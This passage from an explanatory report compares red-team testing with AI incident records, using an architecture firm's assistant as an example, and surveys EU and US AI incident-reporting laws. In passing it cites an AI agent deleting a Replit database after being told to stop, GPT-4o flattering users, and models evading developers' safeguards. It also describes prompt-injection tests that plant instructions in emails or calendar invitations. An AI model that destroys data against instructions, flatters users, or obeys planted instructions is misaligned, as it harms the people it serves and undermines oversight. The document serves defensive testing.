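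Shank and Nahorney say red teams' methods differ from criminals' partly because testers want to be hired again, and stolen passwords look impressive in a report. Testers also can't do everything criminals do, because a client won't let them destroy a database and may not let them take real data out of the building.

Testers can get around some of these limits. The architects' red team, for example, used marked fake files to test whether anyone would notice data being stolen, without taking any real data. A bank could similarly test whether its staff would notice an intruder setting up a way to return later, provided the testers kept a list of everything they left behind.

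Expel can compare only the activity that its staff detected. If an intruder moved through a client's systems undetected for months, as CISA's red team did in a federal network, Expel's figures for real attacks would not include that movement. An intruder whom Expel stopped on the first machine would also have had no chance to reach a second. Skilled intruders may therefore move between machines much more often than these figures suggest.

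This limits how far red teams should follow Shank and Nahorney's main recommendation, to match exercises to how often real attackers use each method. The advice is sensible for a company that has never tested whether it would notice data theft, but it has the same drawback as basing a bank's test only on well-documented attackers.

### The two sources side by side

| | Red teams | Incident records |
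|---|---|---|
| Timing | Can find a weakness before anyone uses it | Usually begin after a failure, and an entry may appear years later |
| Coverage | The systems and harms that somebody chose to test, over a few days or months | Anything that happened to any organisation, if somebody noticed and reported it |
| Bias | Favour attacks that the testers know, are allowed to try and can show to a client | Favour failures that are common, visible and in the interest of somebody to report |
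| Proof of harm | Can prove that a weakness exists, but seldom that anyone would have used it | Can prove that somebody suffered harm, but often not what caused it |
| Cost | The owner pays for skilled work before any harm occurs | Cheap to read, but the victims have already paid |

A bank can read a hundred reports of card fraud for less than one day of testing costs. But for a missile, or a model that could help someone make a weapon, the harm from waiting for the first incident might far outweigh the expense of any test. Owners should rely more on simulated attacks as the worst plausible incident becomes more serious, and as incidents become rarer.

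Neither source provides a failure rate for ordinary use. To estimate one, somebody has to look at a random sample of that use.

The architects check a sample of files for misdirection, which they had left out of their red team test. They pick 400 of the 20,000 files that the assistant sent last year and ask the employees involved whether each went to the right person. Six did not, and none of those six was in the firm's incident record. That rate of 1.5% suggests about 300 misdirected files a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 110 to 650.

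### From incidents to tests and back

The architects can now use each source to improve the other. They start by reading about incidents and demonstrations elsewhere. The Copilot leak gives them a reason to check whether their own assistant acts on an email that nobody has opened. The deleted Replit database is a reason to test what the assistant does when its owner has told it to stop.

Repeating these cases exactly would show only whether the firm has the same weaknesses as somebody else. The testers therefore change one part of a case at a time. They move the attacker's instruction from an email to a calendar invitation, which nobody had tested before. They also change the attacker's goal. An attacker who can't steal a plan might get the assistant to send a builder an old version, and the builder might put a wall in the wrong place. The testers have found no report of this happening, but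 the assistant has the permissions it would need.

Some of the new tests involve no attacker. A tester asks the assistant to send a drawing to a client whose name is almost the same as another client's, or interrupts the assistant halfway through sending a set of files. These tests take little effort to run, and the sample of misdirected files gives the firm reason to expect them to find something.

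*Reality Check* recommends a similar combination for AI systems generally. Red teaming identifies ways a system can fail, and field testing measures how widespread those failures are by observing regular use. Testers then use what they learn about the system's users to help plan the next red team exercise.

In the second year, a caller to the architects' help desk poses as an architect who has lost her phone and persuades the staff to reset her password. The caller then asks the assistant for the plans of a bank branch. The real architect discovers the theft the next morning, when her password no longer works.

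The partners ask why the red team had not warned them. The firm had banned telephone calls to staff, so the answer is that the attack was outside the scope. They lift the ban for the next test. Other answers would have called for other remedies:

- If the testers had tried such calls and failed, the firm might need more persuasive testers or more attempts.
- If they had succeeded and nobody had acted on the report, another test would just produce the same finding.
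- If they had failed because the help desk then had stricter rules, the firm should have tested again when it relaxed them.

OpenAI could have given two of these answers about GPT-4o. Its release process had no test for flattery, and the company released the model even though some testers were uneasy.

The architects write down the theft in the same detail as a red team finding. They also send a short account to other firms that use the assistant, because their help desks may be just as easy to fool. Those firms can then test their help desks with the same call before the thief tries it.

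A firm that follows this cycle too closely may always be preparing for its last incident. If the architects spend all of next year's budget on testing telephone calls, the calendar invitations will go untested again. They decide to give about half of the testers' time to variations of known cases and the rest to exploration. Any such split is a guess, and a firm with a long, detailed incident record might reasonably spend more time on known cases.

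### Which AI incidents companies have to report

The cycle works better if organisations learn from each other's failures, but a company that publishes a failure can lose customers or face a lawsuit. Some governments have therefore begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents. By early December 2026, only two of the main reporting duties in the EU and the US states applied.

| Law | Who has to report | When the duty applies |
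|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, from 2 December 2027 for many systems |

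In the EU, developers of the largest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 of the AI Act applies instead to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job. The Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), keeps the two duties separate. The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for many of these systems and in 2028 for others.

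The draft guidance on Article 73 would make companies report some harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the example of a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient only after a doctor acts on it. This helps because such a case might otherwise be recorded as the doctor's mistake.

In California, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report must give the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. These details are enough to count incidents, but a red team would need much more detail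 to reproduce one. Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

New York and Illinois will both require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). In Illinois, developers will report to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's separate requirement for independent audits begins a year later, in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

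These duties target severe incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the kinds that California counts, including serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The Copilot leak and the flattering version of GPT-4o probably would not have qualified, although testers could learn a great deal from both. Voluntary disclosures and registries will still be the main source of information about cases like these.

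California's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature each year on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that report contains very few incidents, it will be as hard to interpret as the bank's empty help desk record.
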